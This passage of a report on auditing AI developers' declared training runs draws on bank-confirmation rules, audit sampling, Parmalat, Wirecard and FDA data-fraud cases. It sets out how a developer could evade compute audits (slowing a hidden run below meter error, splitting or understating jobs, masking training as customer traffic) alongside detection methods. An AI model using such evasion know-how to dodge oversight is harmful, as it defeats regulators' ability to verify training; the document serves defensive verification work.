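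The current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by others, it requires auditors either to confirm the balance or to look directly at information the outside source maintains. Auditors should choose what to confirm, and should send requests and receive replies directly. They should also consider whether the respondent knows the facts and has any reason to mislead. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or doesn't identify the sender is a warning sign. Many banks answer only through an electronic intermediary, and auditors should not use one whose controls the audited company can override.

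These rules respond to common failures. In the years before the new standard, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors at both large and small firms had mishandled confirmations, in some cases by letting the audited company's staff send or receive them.

An auditor can ask the bank to confirm a stated balance or to fill in the balance on a blank form. The PCAOB says that blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but that fewer recipients may return them. Some requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, and getting no reply to these is not sufficient evidence by itself.

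When an auditor is looking for an omitted training run, asking too narrow a question is a bigger problem than stating the expected figure in the request. If the auditor asks a cloud provider whether the developer used 10 million accelerator-hours through a particular account, the provider can truthfully say yes even if the hidden run used a second account. The auditor should ask for every account and all accelerator-hours supplied to the developer and its affiliates. Similarly, under *AS 2310*, an auditor who confirms cash with a bank should consider asking about the company's other dealings with the bank, such as credit lines and guarantees.

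### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2003) alleged that Parmalat's Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, claimed to hold 3.95 billion euros in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged bank confirmation when they certified its 2002 accounts, and the account at Bank of America did not exist.

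The auditors, Grant Thornton's Italian affiliate, eventually wrote to Bank of America. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the earlier document was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. Storelli writes in *Corporate Governance Failures* that the reply was a three-line fax that Grant Thornton had requested under pressure from the Italian market regulator. Parmalat's main auditor, Deloitte, had relied extensively on Grant Thornton for the offshore companies, so the false confirmation supported both firms' opinions. But Deloitte also helped bring the fraud to light by refusing to certify accounts in October 2003.

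Parmalat hid debts as well as inventing assets. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* put the company's real debt at at least 14.3 billion euros, when it had reported 6.4 billion. Its methods included recording bond repurchases that never happened and leaving liabilities off its books. A missing training run is more like these hidden debts than like the invented account. An honest answer about Bonlat's account would have exposed the false asset, but to find the missing debts an auditor would also have had to ask lenders what Parmalat owed them.

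The audits of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, were weak because the auditor, EY, asked the wrong parties for evidence. Wirecard claimed to hold large sums at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

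In March 2016, a statement by the trustee almost revealed to EY that something was wrong, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's managers hurriedly found an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in response to criticism that it didn't ask OCBC directly. Wirecard later said the money had moved to the Philippines. In June 2020, the banks there told EY that paperwork it had seen was "spurious", according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*.

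A Singapore court has since convicted two men of falsifying accounts linked to Wirecard. Prosecutors said one of them wanted to deceive the auditors with letters containing false confirmations, according to Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*.

*AS 2310* addresses both weaknesses in principle. Direct contact with Bank of America would have exposed the forgery, and an auditor who considered the trustee's incentives would have had reason to contact the bank as well. But a trustee is also a third party, and an auditor who wants to finish the audit could mistake his letter for independent evidence. The standard is also too recent for there to be much evidence of how well it works.

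A developer that rents its chips through a small reseller could put an auditor of training records in EY's position. The auditor should request the figures directly from whoever operates the machines, using an address it has found independently. A false answer would be harder to arrange than at Wirecard in one respect, because a cloud provider that understated the developer's usage would contradict its own bills. But the developer could still hide usage at a provider that the auditor never asks. The auditor can look for such providers by searching the developer's payments for any supplier that might sell computing power.

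### The plants missing from the FDA's catalogue

Regulators have the same problem with their own lists. The FDA compiles a catalogue of drug plants from registrations and other data, then uses it to choose which plants to inspect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that the FDA didn't know how many foreign plants were subject to inspection. Some plants in the catalogue had closed or didn't make drugs for the American market, and some that should have been listed had never registered.

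By the time GAO published *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), the FDA had become much better at removing plants that didn't belong on its list. Its China office telephoned newly registered plants to check what they did. In the 2017 and 2018 financial years, about 40 per cent of the inspections assigned to that office were for plants not subject to inspection. In 2019 the share was below 10 per cent, according to an official.

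All those calls started from the list, so they couldn't reach plants that had never registered. FDA officials told GAO that the catalogue still lacked some foreign plants whose products reach the United States indirectly. For example, a Chinese factory might sell an active ingredient to a German company that makes an over-the-counter medicine and ships it to America. The Chinese factory is subject to inspection but may not understand that it has to register. Officials believed the number of such plants was "substantial", based on the unregistered plants inspectors had come across, not a count.

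The gap is largest where the FDA has no second document to compare with its catalogue. Makers of prescription drugs must name their ingredient suppliers when they apply for approval, so the agency can check those names against the catalogue. Many over-the-counter medicines, including aspirin, need no individual application. The FDA finds some of the missing plants when an inspector at a medicine factory checks who supplied its ingredients.

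A plant missing from the FDA's catalogue also cannot be selected for routine inspection. The catalogue for 2020 held about 4,200 plants, and the agency used a risk model to choose 1,500 of them. Officials said the process ensured that every plant would be inspected at least once every five years, but that assurance can cover only plants in the catalogue.

A list of training jobs can have unintentional gaps of the same kind. A contractor or foreign subsidiary may train part of a model without realising that the declaration covers its work. The auditor can copy the inspectors' method by taking a finished model and tracing the checkpoint it started from, the company that produced its training data, and the jobs behind each. This won't find a run whose results the developer has kept separate from every model the auditor can see.

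### Measuring the hidden run

Suppose the cluster in the running example does only training, and an independent meter measures the accelerator-hours it uses, with an error of up to 2 per cent. The developer did not declare one run, which used 600 of the 1,200 accelerators for a week, or 100,800 accelerator-hours. Declared jobs kept the other 600 busy that week.

| Accelerator-hours | Whole year | Week of the hidden run |
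|---|---|---|
| Maximum supply | 10,512,000 | 201,600 |
| Declared use | 10,000,000 | 100,800 |
| Actual use | 10,100,800 | 201,600 |
| Missing from the list | 100,800 | 100,800 |
| Meter error, up to | 202,000 | 4,000 |

Over the year, the missing hours are about 1 per cent of the total, which is half the meter's possible error. A yearly reading that matched the declaration or was slightly above it would not rule out the hidden run. In the week of the run, the missing hours are half of the cluster's capacity and 25 times the possible error. The auditor can therefore find the run with the same meter if it is read weekly and the declaration gives the start and end of each job.

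The developer could respond by running the job more slowly. A run on 24 accelerators would create a weekly gap of 2 per cent, which is within the meter's error, but it would take 4,200 hours, or 25 weeks instead of one. That delay would be a considerable disadvantage in a competitive industry, though perhaps an acceptable one. If the meter's error is mostly a constant bias, the auditor may be able to detect the slow run by comparing weeks, because the gap between metered and declared hours would widen when the run began and narrow when it ended.

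The developer could also overstate how many accelerators the remaining jobs on the list used. If a declared job used 300 accelerators during that week and the developer records 900, the totals match again. But hiding the omission now depends on a false entry, which the auditor can look for by checking the jobs on the list. The job's saved measurements would show too little training for 900 accelerators.

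A weekly gap proves that the list of runs is incomplete, but it doesn't show what the missing hours were used for. Zhao would call the developer's denial that it did agentic reinforcement learning undecidable at this point, and would have the auditor name the record that could settle it. A training rule could require the developer to explain the gap, as § 211.192 does for a drug maker with an unexplained yield. Otherwise a developer might be better off losing an incriminating record than producing it.

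If the developer mislabelled the run instead of omitting it, the declared total already includes its hours, so both the yearly and the weekly checks would pass even with a more precise meter.

### Who could play the bank's part

Zhao recommends that rules for AI agents require a "named second writer", someone outside the audited team who keeps a parallel record of important actions. For training, the closest equivalent to a bank is a cloud provider, which has records of the machines it supplied, to whom and for how long, because it bills for them. But its bills may show only reserved capacity, which customers pay for whether or not they use it. To measure use, the auditor would also need the provider's operating data.

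Cloud providers may also not be independent of the AI companies they serve. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. By the logic of *AS 2310*, an auditor can still use their answers but should take these ties into account and look for evidence from someone with less at stake.

A power utility has little interest in how a customer trains its models, and it already meters electricity for billing. But its meter covers the whole site, including cooling. Converting kilowatt-hours into accelerator-hours requires assumptions about how much power the chips draw when busy and when idle, so the error may be more than 2 per cent. Some data centres also generate part of their own electricity, which the utility's meter would not record.

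Neither source separates training from serving customers. Developers use similar chips for both, and in agentic reinforcement learning much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts, which looks much like answering customers' requests. A developer could hide a training run among its customer traffic. The declaration would therefore have to cover all accelerator use, and the auditor would have to compare the hours attributed to customers with the volume of requests the developer billed.

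A chip maker can confirm how many accelerators it sold and to whom. It cannot tell how a buyer used them, but its sales records could reveal a cluster that the developer left off the list, much as supplier records can reveal an unregistered medicine factory. Resale and leasing weaken this check, because the first buyer may not be the user.

When a developer owns its data centre, the auditor loses the most useful of these sources, because the developer keeps every record of which machines ran when. The chip maker can still confirm capacity, and the utility can still confirm the site's electricity use. Moving the developer's records to another department helps against a dishonest engineer but does little against senior managers, who can give orders to both departments. Having a subsidiary run the data centre leaves the same weakness.

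The utility or the regulator could partly solve this problem by installing and sealing its own meter on the power supply to each cluster. The auditor would then have weekly totals without relying on the developer's figures, but an inspector would have to visit the site to check that no electricity reaches the chips by another route.

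## Choosing how many records to test, and what a clean sample proves

Because comparing totals cannot reveal a mislabelled run, an auditor has to open the records of individual jobs and check that each job was what the developer said. Even a quick review of all 2,000 jobs in the running example would take one person about a year, and a check thorough enough to expose a deliberate lie would take much longer. So the auditor will probably test some of the jobs and draw a conclusion about the rest.

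Financial auditors faced the same choice more than a century ago. According to the AICPA's *Proposed audit guide* (1982), a draft handbook from the American accountants' professional body, many audits before the twentieth century covered every transaction. As companies grew too large for that, auditors began testing selected items, but they had little agreement on how many to test. In 1955 the institute published the samples that several accountants thought necessary for a single case and found "no clear-cut pattern".

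### What the auditor decides first

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as evaluating a group of items by applying a procedure to only some of them. It leaves the sample size to the auditor's judgment but lists the factors the auditor must consider.

Tolerable misstatement is the largest error the group could contain without making the accounts materially wrong. When the auditor tests whether staff followed a control, such as a required approval, the equivalent is a tolerable rate of deviations. The standard suggests 5 per cent or less for an auditor who relies heavily on the control, and 10 per cent or more for one who relies on it less or has other evidence. The auditor also estimates the expected misstatement, because a larger expected error requires a larger sample to show that the total is tolerable.

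Finally, the auditor chooses an acceptable risk of incorrect acceptance, where the sample looks fine but the group is not. The PCAOB is less concerned about the opposite mistake, incorrect rejection, because further work would ordinarily correct it. The same should be true for training records, as long as the auditor investigates before accusing anyone.

The acceptable risk depends on what other evidence the auditor has. An appendix to the standard expresses this as a product:

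AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a material misstatement. IR is the chance that one arises, CR the chance that the company's controls miss it, and AP the chance that the auditor's other procedures miss it. TD is the chance the auditor can accept that the sample also misses it. If AR is 5 per cent, IR is 100 per cent, CR is 50 per cent and AP is 30 per cent, then TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33 per cent. An auditor with no other evidence would have to keep TD at 5 per cent, which takes a much larger sample.

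An auditor of training records should be cautious about testing fewer records on the strength of controls and other tests. Multiplying the risks that each will miss a false record assumes that those risks are independent, but a manager who orders a false label can also override the control and prepare an explanation for the auditor's other tests.

All of this concerns sampling risk, the chance that a sample misleads because it differs from the whole. *AS 2315* uses "nonsampling risk" for everything else that can go wrong, including an examiner reading a false document without recognising that it is false. The standard claims that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, and its formula assumes that the risk is negligible.

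An amended version of *AS 2315* takes effect on 15 December 2026. The only change is the removal of a reference, at the end of the paragraph on nonsampling risk, to a standard that the board is withdrawing (PCAOB, 2024). The PCAOB (2025) postponed the change by a year and kept the December date when it revised its quality-control rules again in September 2026. The calculations below are the same under both versions.

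### From a tolerable rate to a sample size

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the jobs on a list have false labels, and the auditor draws jobs at random. A single draw misses the false jobs with probability 1 − *p*. If the sample is a small part of the list, the draws are nearly independent, so *n* draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no larger than the acceptable risk:

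(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ risk

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

*n* ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 jobs. For a tolerable rate of 1 per cent and the same risk, it is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 jobs. At a 5 per cent risk, three divided by the tolerable rate is a good approximation.

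An example in *AS 2315* agrees with this formula, although the standard doesn't print the formula itself. In the example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 per cent is acceptably low. The formula puts that risk at 4.6 per cent. Under the standard, an auditor who finds two or more deviations may conclude that the risk is too high. To be able to accept one deviation, an auditor has to plan for 93 items instead of 59.

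Auditors call a risk of 5 per cent "95 per cent confidence". This means that if 5 per cent or more of the jobs were false, at least 95 out of 100 samples would include a false job. People can easily misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the list has no false jobs.

The number of records to test hardly depends on the length of the list. Fifty-nine are enough whether the list has 2,000 jobs or two million, so an auditor who wants to know how common a problem is can find out with very little work.

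### What audit firms use

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international accounting firms. For tests of controls, the firms typically planned for no deviations, with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 to 10 per cent and 90 to 95 per cent confidence, which gives samples of 22 to 59 items. For tests of individual transactions and balances, samples ranged from 1 to 200 items, mostly between 10 and 100.

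Confidence levels for transactions and balances varied much more, from 30 to 96 per cent. One firm would accept 30 per cent when its other procedures were effective and it judged the risks low, but wanted 95 per cent for an account with significant risks. At a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, the formula requires only seven items for 30 per cent confidence.

Five of the firms allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, in which an auditor picks items by hand rather than at random, and only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues note some evidence that auditors struggle to choose unbiased samples this way. The practice would be dangerous in an audit of training records, because someone choosing training jobs by hand might skip the long and confusing ones, where a false label is easiest to hide. Drawing jobs with a random-number generator avoids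 this problem and takes very little effort.

Respondents also said their teams misunderstand the errors they find. Auditors are supposed to project an error in the sample to the whole group. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement should project $60,000. One respondent said teams sometimes don't do this because the error in the sample looks small.

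British regulators have found similar problems more recently. The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* examined the methods of seven large firms and found that auditors did not sufficiently document the judgments behind their sample sizes. According to *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, a summary by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, auditors often used haphazard selection where the FRC would prefer random selection. ICAS adds that on its own monitoring visits it regularly finds firms capping their sample sizes.

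These figures show how much testing large firms consider enough when the sample is one of many pieces of evidence. They don't measure how often a sample of 22 or 59 items catches a fraud.

### One false job among 2,000

Suppose the auditor in the running example draws 59 of the 2,000 jobs at random, examines them perfectly and finds nothing wrong. If 97 of the 2,000 jobs had false labels, about one sample in twenty would still include none of them. So the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 100 jobs have false labels. But a single false label makes the declaration untrue, and a clean sample of this size is almost no evidence that there are none.

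The chance that a sample includes one particular job is the sample size divided by the number of jobs. With 59 draws it is 3 per cent, and with 299 it is 15 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of including the mislabelled run, the auditor would have to examine 1,900 of the 2,000 jobs.

Financial auditors can accept this because they usually want to know whether errors add up to a material sum. If a clerk misreads the currency on one invoice in ten, a modest sample will almost certainly include some of those invoices, and the auditor can estimate the total effect. But if a developer deliberately falsifies one of 2,000 records, a modest random sample will probably contain only true records and look clean.

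A plain random sample is still useful for judging whether the developer keeps good records. If a second engineer is supposed to approve every job's description, checking 59 jobs will show whether that usually happens. The sample may also reveal accidental mislabelling, which matters because a deliberate false label is harder to notice among many careless ones.

Under *AS 2315*, an auditor testing controls ordinarily counts a selected item that can't be examined as a deviation. In a test of transactions, the auditor considers whether the conclusion would change if the item were misstated and, if so, looks for other evidence. The auditor must also consider whether the missing document casts doubt on management's integrity. An auditor of training records should apply the stricter rule, the one for controls, to every job. If the developer has lost the logs of a selected job, the auditor should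 count the job as a failure and not draw a replacement, so that the developer gains nothing by losing a file.

### Weighting the sample by compute

Most of the large firms in the survey favoured statistical methods for testing transactions, most commonly monetary-unit sampling. In this method, the auditor samples individual dollars instead of invoices. If the invoices total $1 million, the auditor picks perhaps 50 of those dollars at random and examines the whole invoice each one belongs to. Each pick is therefore 200 times as likely to land on a $20,000 invoice as on a $100 one. This concentrates the testing on the invoices where errors could distort the accounts most.

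For training records, the natural unit is the accelerator-hour. The auditor lists the jobs, numbers their hours from 1 to 10 million, draws random numbers and examines the job that contains each selected hour. The mislabelled run used 100,000 hours, so each draw has a 1 per cent chance of landing in it. With 59 draws, the chance of selecting the run at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or 45 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when the auditor draws jobs with equal chances. With 299 draws, the two chances are 95 per cent and 15 per cent. The auditor may have fewer jobs to examine than draws, because several draws can land in the same large job.

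The auditor can do even better by spacing the draws evenly. If the auditor starts at a random hour and then takes every 100,000th hour, this makes 100 draws and cannot miss any job that used at least 100,000 hours.

The developer might split the run into 200 jobs of 500 hours to evade a size threshold for human review. The pieces still add up to 1 per cent of the hours, so independent draws are as likely to hit one of them as to hit the unsplit run. Evenly spaced draws could miss them all, unless the auditor treats jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints as one item. But splitting the run also makes false jobs more common, at 200 of 2,199, and a plain random sample of 59 jobs would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time.

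Understating the run's size would work better for the developer. If it recorded only 10,000 hours for the run, the chance of drawing it in 299 attempts would fall from 95 to about 26 per cent. If it omitted the run entirely, no sampling method could select it. The auditor should therefore take the hours from the scheduler's log or an independent meter, and reconcile them with the declared total before sampling.

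### Recognising a false record

To catch a false job, the examiner has to draw it in the sample and then notice that it is false. The chance of catching it is therefore the chance of drawing it multiplied by the chance of recognising it as false once it is drawn. Nobody has measured the chance of recognition for AI training records, so the table uses two invented values for it.

| How the auditor chooses jobs | Chance of drawing the mislabelled run | Chance of catching it, if examiners recognise 90% of false records | Chance of catching it, if they recognise 50% |
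|---|---|---|---|
| 59 jobs, equal chances | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| 299 jobs, equal chances | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| 59 draws, weighted by compute | 45% | 40% | 22% |
| 299 draws, weighted by compute | 95% | 86% | 48% |
| All 2,000 jobs | 100% | 90% | 50% |

If examiners recognise half of the false records, testing all 2,000 jobs instead of 299 weighted draws raises the chance of catching the run only from 48 to 50 per cent. Training the examiners, or giving them more time and access, could raise it far more. An auditor with 2,000 hours would probably do better to spend 20 hours on each of 100 well-chosen jobs than one hour on every job.

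The PCAOB's belief that supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible is hard to accept here, because auditors rarely authenticate documents. An examiner who reads only a job's description, approval and final settings would find nothing wrong with a carefully mislabelled run. The examiner also needs the code, the settings history, some of the model's saved attempts and the checkpoints, which are harder to falsify consistently.

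An auditor could measure how often its examiners miss jobs with false labels. A separate team would prepare some small, falsely labeled jobs and mix their records into the set the examiners read. If the examiners caught six out of ten, the auditor would know that even a complete review might miss a large share of false jobs. The test jobs would have to be as well disguised as a real fraud. Ten jobs are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would be better than assuming that the examiners miss nothing.

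### Choosing jobs on purpose

Financial auditors examine their largest items individually instead of relying on a sample to include them. The AICPA gives the example of a company that added $2 million of buildings and equipment to its books. Five additions account for $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones make up the rest. The auditor might examine all five large additions and then decide whether to sample the other 400. Under *AS 2315*, auditors should likewise examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues required or encouraged this for items larger than the tolerable misstatement.

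The same approach works well for training, because only a few jobs can be very large. No more than 100 jobs can each use 100,000 of the declared 10 million hours. Suppose that the 60 largest jobs, including the mislabelled run, used 8 million hours and the other 1,940 used 2 million. The auditor examines all 60, so the mislabelled run is certain to be examined, and then makes 59 compute-weighted draws from the rest. If the developer had instead spread 100,000 hours of forbidden training over small jobs, these would make up 5 per cent of the remaining hours, and the draws would include at least one of those jobs with 95 per cent probability. The plan takes at most 119 examinations, compared with up to 299 if the auditor did not divide the jobs by size.

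Size is only one reason to choose a job. The PCAOB describes sampling as especially useful where auditors have no special knowledge of which items are likely to be wrong. With training records they would often have some. Good candidates include:

- jobs in the line of checkpoints behind a model the developer has released
- jobs labelled as evaluations that nevertheless saved new weights
- jobs that a team working on AI agents submitted
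- jobs whose description or settings changed after the start.

Pattern tests on the whole set of records can suggest more.

Targeted selection is better than random sampling for finding a single deliberate falsehood, but the chosen jobs don't represent the others, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong with them can't calculate how many false jobs may remain. A developer that learns the selection criteria can also design its false job to avoid them. The auditor should therefore include some randomly chosen jobs in every audit, and draw them only after the developer has handed over a fixed list of jobs with a hash of each record. The developer then can't predict which jobs will be drawn, or alter a record afterwards and still have it match its hash.

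### Re-running part of a job

Paper records can't settle every doubt about a job, but computations are unusual in that someone else can repeat them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), discusses re-running training between randomly chosen pairs of adjacent checkpoints. The auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. This would take place on secured computers that both sides could trust, to protect the developer's secrets.

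Two recent proposals also require the trainer to commit to the evidence before the sample is drawn. *SciCheck* (2026) is designed for scientists who check each other's training runs. The trainer hashes all the checkpoints from one pass through the data and publishes a single value that combines the hashes. A random number created only after that determines which segments the verifier will re-run. The trainer keeps those segments and can delete the other checkpoints, which also reduces the storage problem. *OVIG* (2026) also requires a commitment to the checkpoints before the draw, but it relies on a public task that fixes the whole course of training in advance, so it would not suit a developer whose engineers change the settings halfway through.

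The result won't usually match to the last digit, because training depends partly on the hardware and on small random variations in its calculations. *SciCheck* handles this by comparing the size of the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments, the random variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating.

The 18 checkpoints in the mathematics job described earlier divide it into 18 segments of 768 accelerator-hours each, and the 41 hours with a limit of 40 tool calls fall within four of them. Suppose the developer had deleted the higher limit from the history and declared a limit of three throughout. An auditor who re-ran one randomly chosen segment would have a 22 per cent chance of picking one of the four. Re-running five segments would raise the chance of including at least one of them to 77 per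 cent and would take 3,840 accelerator-hours, or 28 per cent of the original job. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor would have to re-run nine segments, half the job. If the developer had misdescribed the whole job, re-running any one segment would be enough to test the description.

A match is good evidence that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. It doesn't show that the method was permitted, so the auditor still has to read the code and check, for example, how many tool calls it allows. But the auditor can be more confident that this is the code the developer actually used. If the weights don't match, the auditor has a reason to investigate but not proof of a lie, since the developer may have lost a setting or recorded the wrong software version.

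A match in one segment also proves nothing about segments the auditor didn't re-run or jobs missing from the list. It doesn't show where the data came from either, so a job that trained a model to imitate transcripts from a hidden agentic run would reproduce perfectly.

Researchers know of ways to make a false training history pass a re-run, and they have done only limited testing of the defences. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining re-running with other checks, such as whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data to the expected degree. One of the stronger checks requires the training data to be in a verifiably random order, so it doesn't work for online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its data as it trains. Baker and colleagues suggest examining how the developer generated that data instead, but how to do this is still an open research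 problem. Re-running is thus better suited to testing a job declared as ordinary training on a fixed dataset than one declared as permitted reinforcement learning. Permitted reinforcement learning is also the label a developer would find it easiest to put on a forbidden agentic run.

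## Searching whole record sets for signs of fabrication

Re-running every training job is too expensive, but a computer can compare the numbers in all 2,000 logs at almost no cost and pick out the odd ones for a closer look. Regulators have caught several drug-testing laboratories this way. Financial auditors also have to search a company's books for suspicious entries, although the evidence that this works is weaker.

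### How invented numbers differ from real ones

Real measurements contain noise, and people are bad at imitating it. Someone who invents a series of readings tends to make it too smooth or to copy an earlier series and change a few values. Invented time stamps can contradict other records, for example by placing a measurement before the instrument was switched on.

People also favour certain digits when they make up numbers. When a technician counts several hundred cells, the last digit should be about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, because nothing in the experiment makes 347 more likely than 348. In 1,000 genuine counts, each last digit should appear about 80 to 120 times, so a digit that appears 150 times needs an explanation.

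Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, applied this test to several hundred experiments in radiation biology. They compared one researcher's figures with those of nine colleagues and three outside laboratories. They also examined cell colonies that researchers had counted in sets of three. Someone who invents three counts to reach a desired average may use the average itself as one of them, and real sets contain their own average less often. The tests repeatedly found patterns in this researcher's data that would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. Such tests need the raw counts, because a published average doesn't show the counts' last digits or the sets of three.

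### Two failures that average to a pass

Before the FDA approves a generic drug, the maker usually has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs the generic much as it does the original. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take both products at different times and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. The laboratory calculates the average ratio of the generic's peak concentration to the original's. For the generic to pass, the 90 per cent confidence interval for that ratio normally has to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. Drug companies often hire contract laboratories for this work, which may want to please their clients by reporting a pass.

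In 2021 the FDA rejected all studies by Panexcell, a laboratory in Mumbai, and the FDA did the same to Synchron, in Ahmedabad. Inspectors had asked each laboratory to split one study in two and recalculate the results:

| Laboratory and volunteers | Ratio of peak concentrations | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panexcell, 1–12 | 71% | 65–78% | Fail |
| Panexcell, 13–24 | 142% | 124–162% | Fail |
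| Panexcell, all 24 | 101% | 87–116% | Pass |
| Synchron, 1–41 | 136% | 116–159% | Fail |
| Synchron, 42–72 | 74% | 61–89% | Fail |
| Synchron, all 72 | 104% | 90–119% | Pass |

The averages are geometric, so Panexcell's two equal groups combine as √(0.7126 × 1.4180), or 1.005. Both groups failed by a wide margin, but in opposite directions, so the combined result was almost perfect. Results from healthy volunteers should not shift like this halfway through a study.

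*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes a method of cheating that would produce this pattern. The laboratory sees from early results that the product will fail, so it analyses the same volunteers' blood again under new names, with the labels of the two products swapped. Sometimes it also dilutes samples. If the true ratio is 1.36, swapping the labels gives 1 / 1.36, or 0.74, which is the ratio in Synchron's second group.

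If a laboratory uses the same blood for two volunteers, their drug concentration curves should also match. The FDA found 16 pairs of Synchron volunteers whose drug concentrations rose and fell almost identically, and every pair had one volunteer from the first group and one from the second. Only about half of all possible pairs are split this way, so if the matches were coincidences, the chance of all 16 being split would be about 0.5¹⁶, or one in 65,000. Inspectors also found a notebook at the laboratory that listed 14 of the pairs.

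Both laboratories said they had investigated and found no errors. Synchron argued that absorption of the drug varies widely even within one person. The FDA replied that such variation would be spread across the whole study and make matching curves rarer. Synchron also pointed to four of its other studies with the same split as evidence that the split was normal. The FDA took this as a sign that the problem was systemic, since it had not seen the pattern when other laboratories tested the same drugs.

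Panexcell removed the volunteers with suspicious data from one study and showed that the product still passed. That did not explain how the suspicious data had arisen, so it gave the FDA no reason to trust the rest. By then the agency had found similar anomalies in 11 more of Panexcell's studies. The FDA agreed that Synchron's records were complete, but doubted that they were true.

### What Synapse's data showed

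The FDA's analysis of submitted data also exposed Synapse Labs, in Pune, according to the FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024). In one study, the ratios for the first half of the volunteers scattered normally, but those for the second half stayed close to 1. In another, the FDA found that Synapse had replaced valid measurements with repeat measurements, which turned a fail into a pass. A third study had four dosing groups. The first three together had a ratio of 125 per cent on one measure of total absorption and failed. The fourth group's ratio was 83 per cent, and the study passed only when that group was included.

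Two of Synapse's curves differed by less than 20 per cent at 13 of the 15 time points that could be measured reliably. Synapse disputed how similar they were, citing a 183 per cent difference at the last time point, where concentrations were too low to measure reliably. In another study, Synapse subtracted each volunteer's natural iron level before comparing the curves, which made an 18 per cent difference in the raw data look like 600 per cent. A developer could similarly hide a copied training curve by rescaling it, which is another reason to keep the original measurements.

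Synapse and Synchron both told the FDA that earlier inspections had not raised these problems. The data had also passed through the approval process. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reported that more than 100 generic applications, and potentially 200, were downgraded over data from Panexcell and Synchron. So the searches found fraud that inspectors and reviewers had missed, but only after companies had used the data to seek approval for many drugs.

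### From an odd pattern to a finding

FDA reviewers use software to find anomalies. Ren (2026), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, explains that they also look at studies of the same drug from other laboratories, ask the applicant for an explanation and can request an inspection. In one case, reviewers found nearly identical curves in applications from two companies that had used the same laboratory. Neither company could have found the match in its own data. A regulator that held training records from several years or developers could make similar comparisons.

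The FDA can also re-measure stored blood samples. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) describes a study of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in which the FDA suspected that someone had substituted or manipulated the later volunteers' samples. Investigators collected and re-measured 2,392 stored samples. The comparison suggested that the laboratory had altered the volume of plasma it analysed, probably to lower the peak ratio. In a training audit, re-running a segment between saved checkpoints could serve the same purpose.

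Fuglsang describes two sets of programs that regulators have used extensively. The Buster routines plot how a study's result changes as the laboratory adds volunteers, and can reveal a sudden change of direction. The SaToWIB routines rank pairs of concentration curves by similarity. The FDA has its own tool, DABERS.

Schütz (2024) writes in *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* that none of these programs is a formal test for data manipulation, so they have no standard error rates. Users have to judge how similar is too similar, and when a study is carried out in groups, the groups can differ by chance. Schütz also warns of an arms race in which laboratories learn to fool the software. He quotes an FDA plan to use machine learning on these data, in which the agency acknowledges that there are currently no practical guidelines on how similar two people's curves can be.

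Some methods of finding fabricated data at clinical-trial sites have published error rates, but these come from very few frauds. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review of these methods, includes a test by Van den Bor and colleagues on a trial with one fraudulent centre. The median false-alarm rate was below 10 per cent in every scenario. With some settings, the method caught the fraudulent centre every time with 2 per cent false alarms, but someone searching a new trial wouldn't know in advance which settings would work that well. In another study in the review, one scenario scored at least 98 per cent on every measure of accuracy, but nobody knew the true status of 15 of the study's 17 sites.

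### Searching a company's ledger

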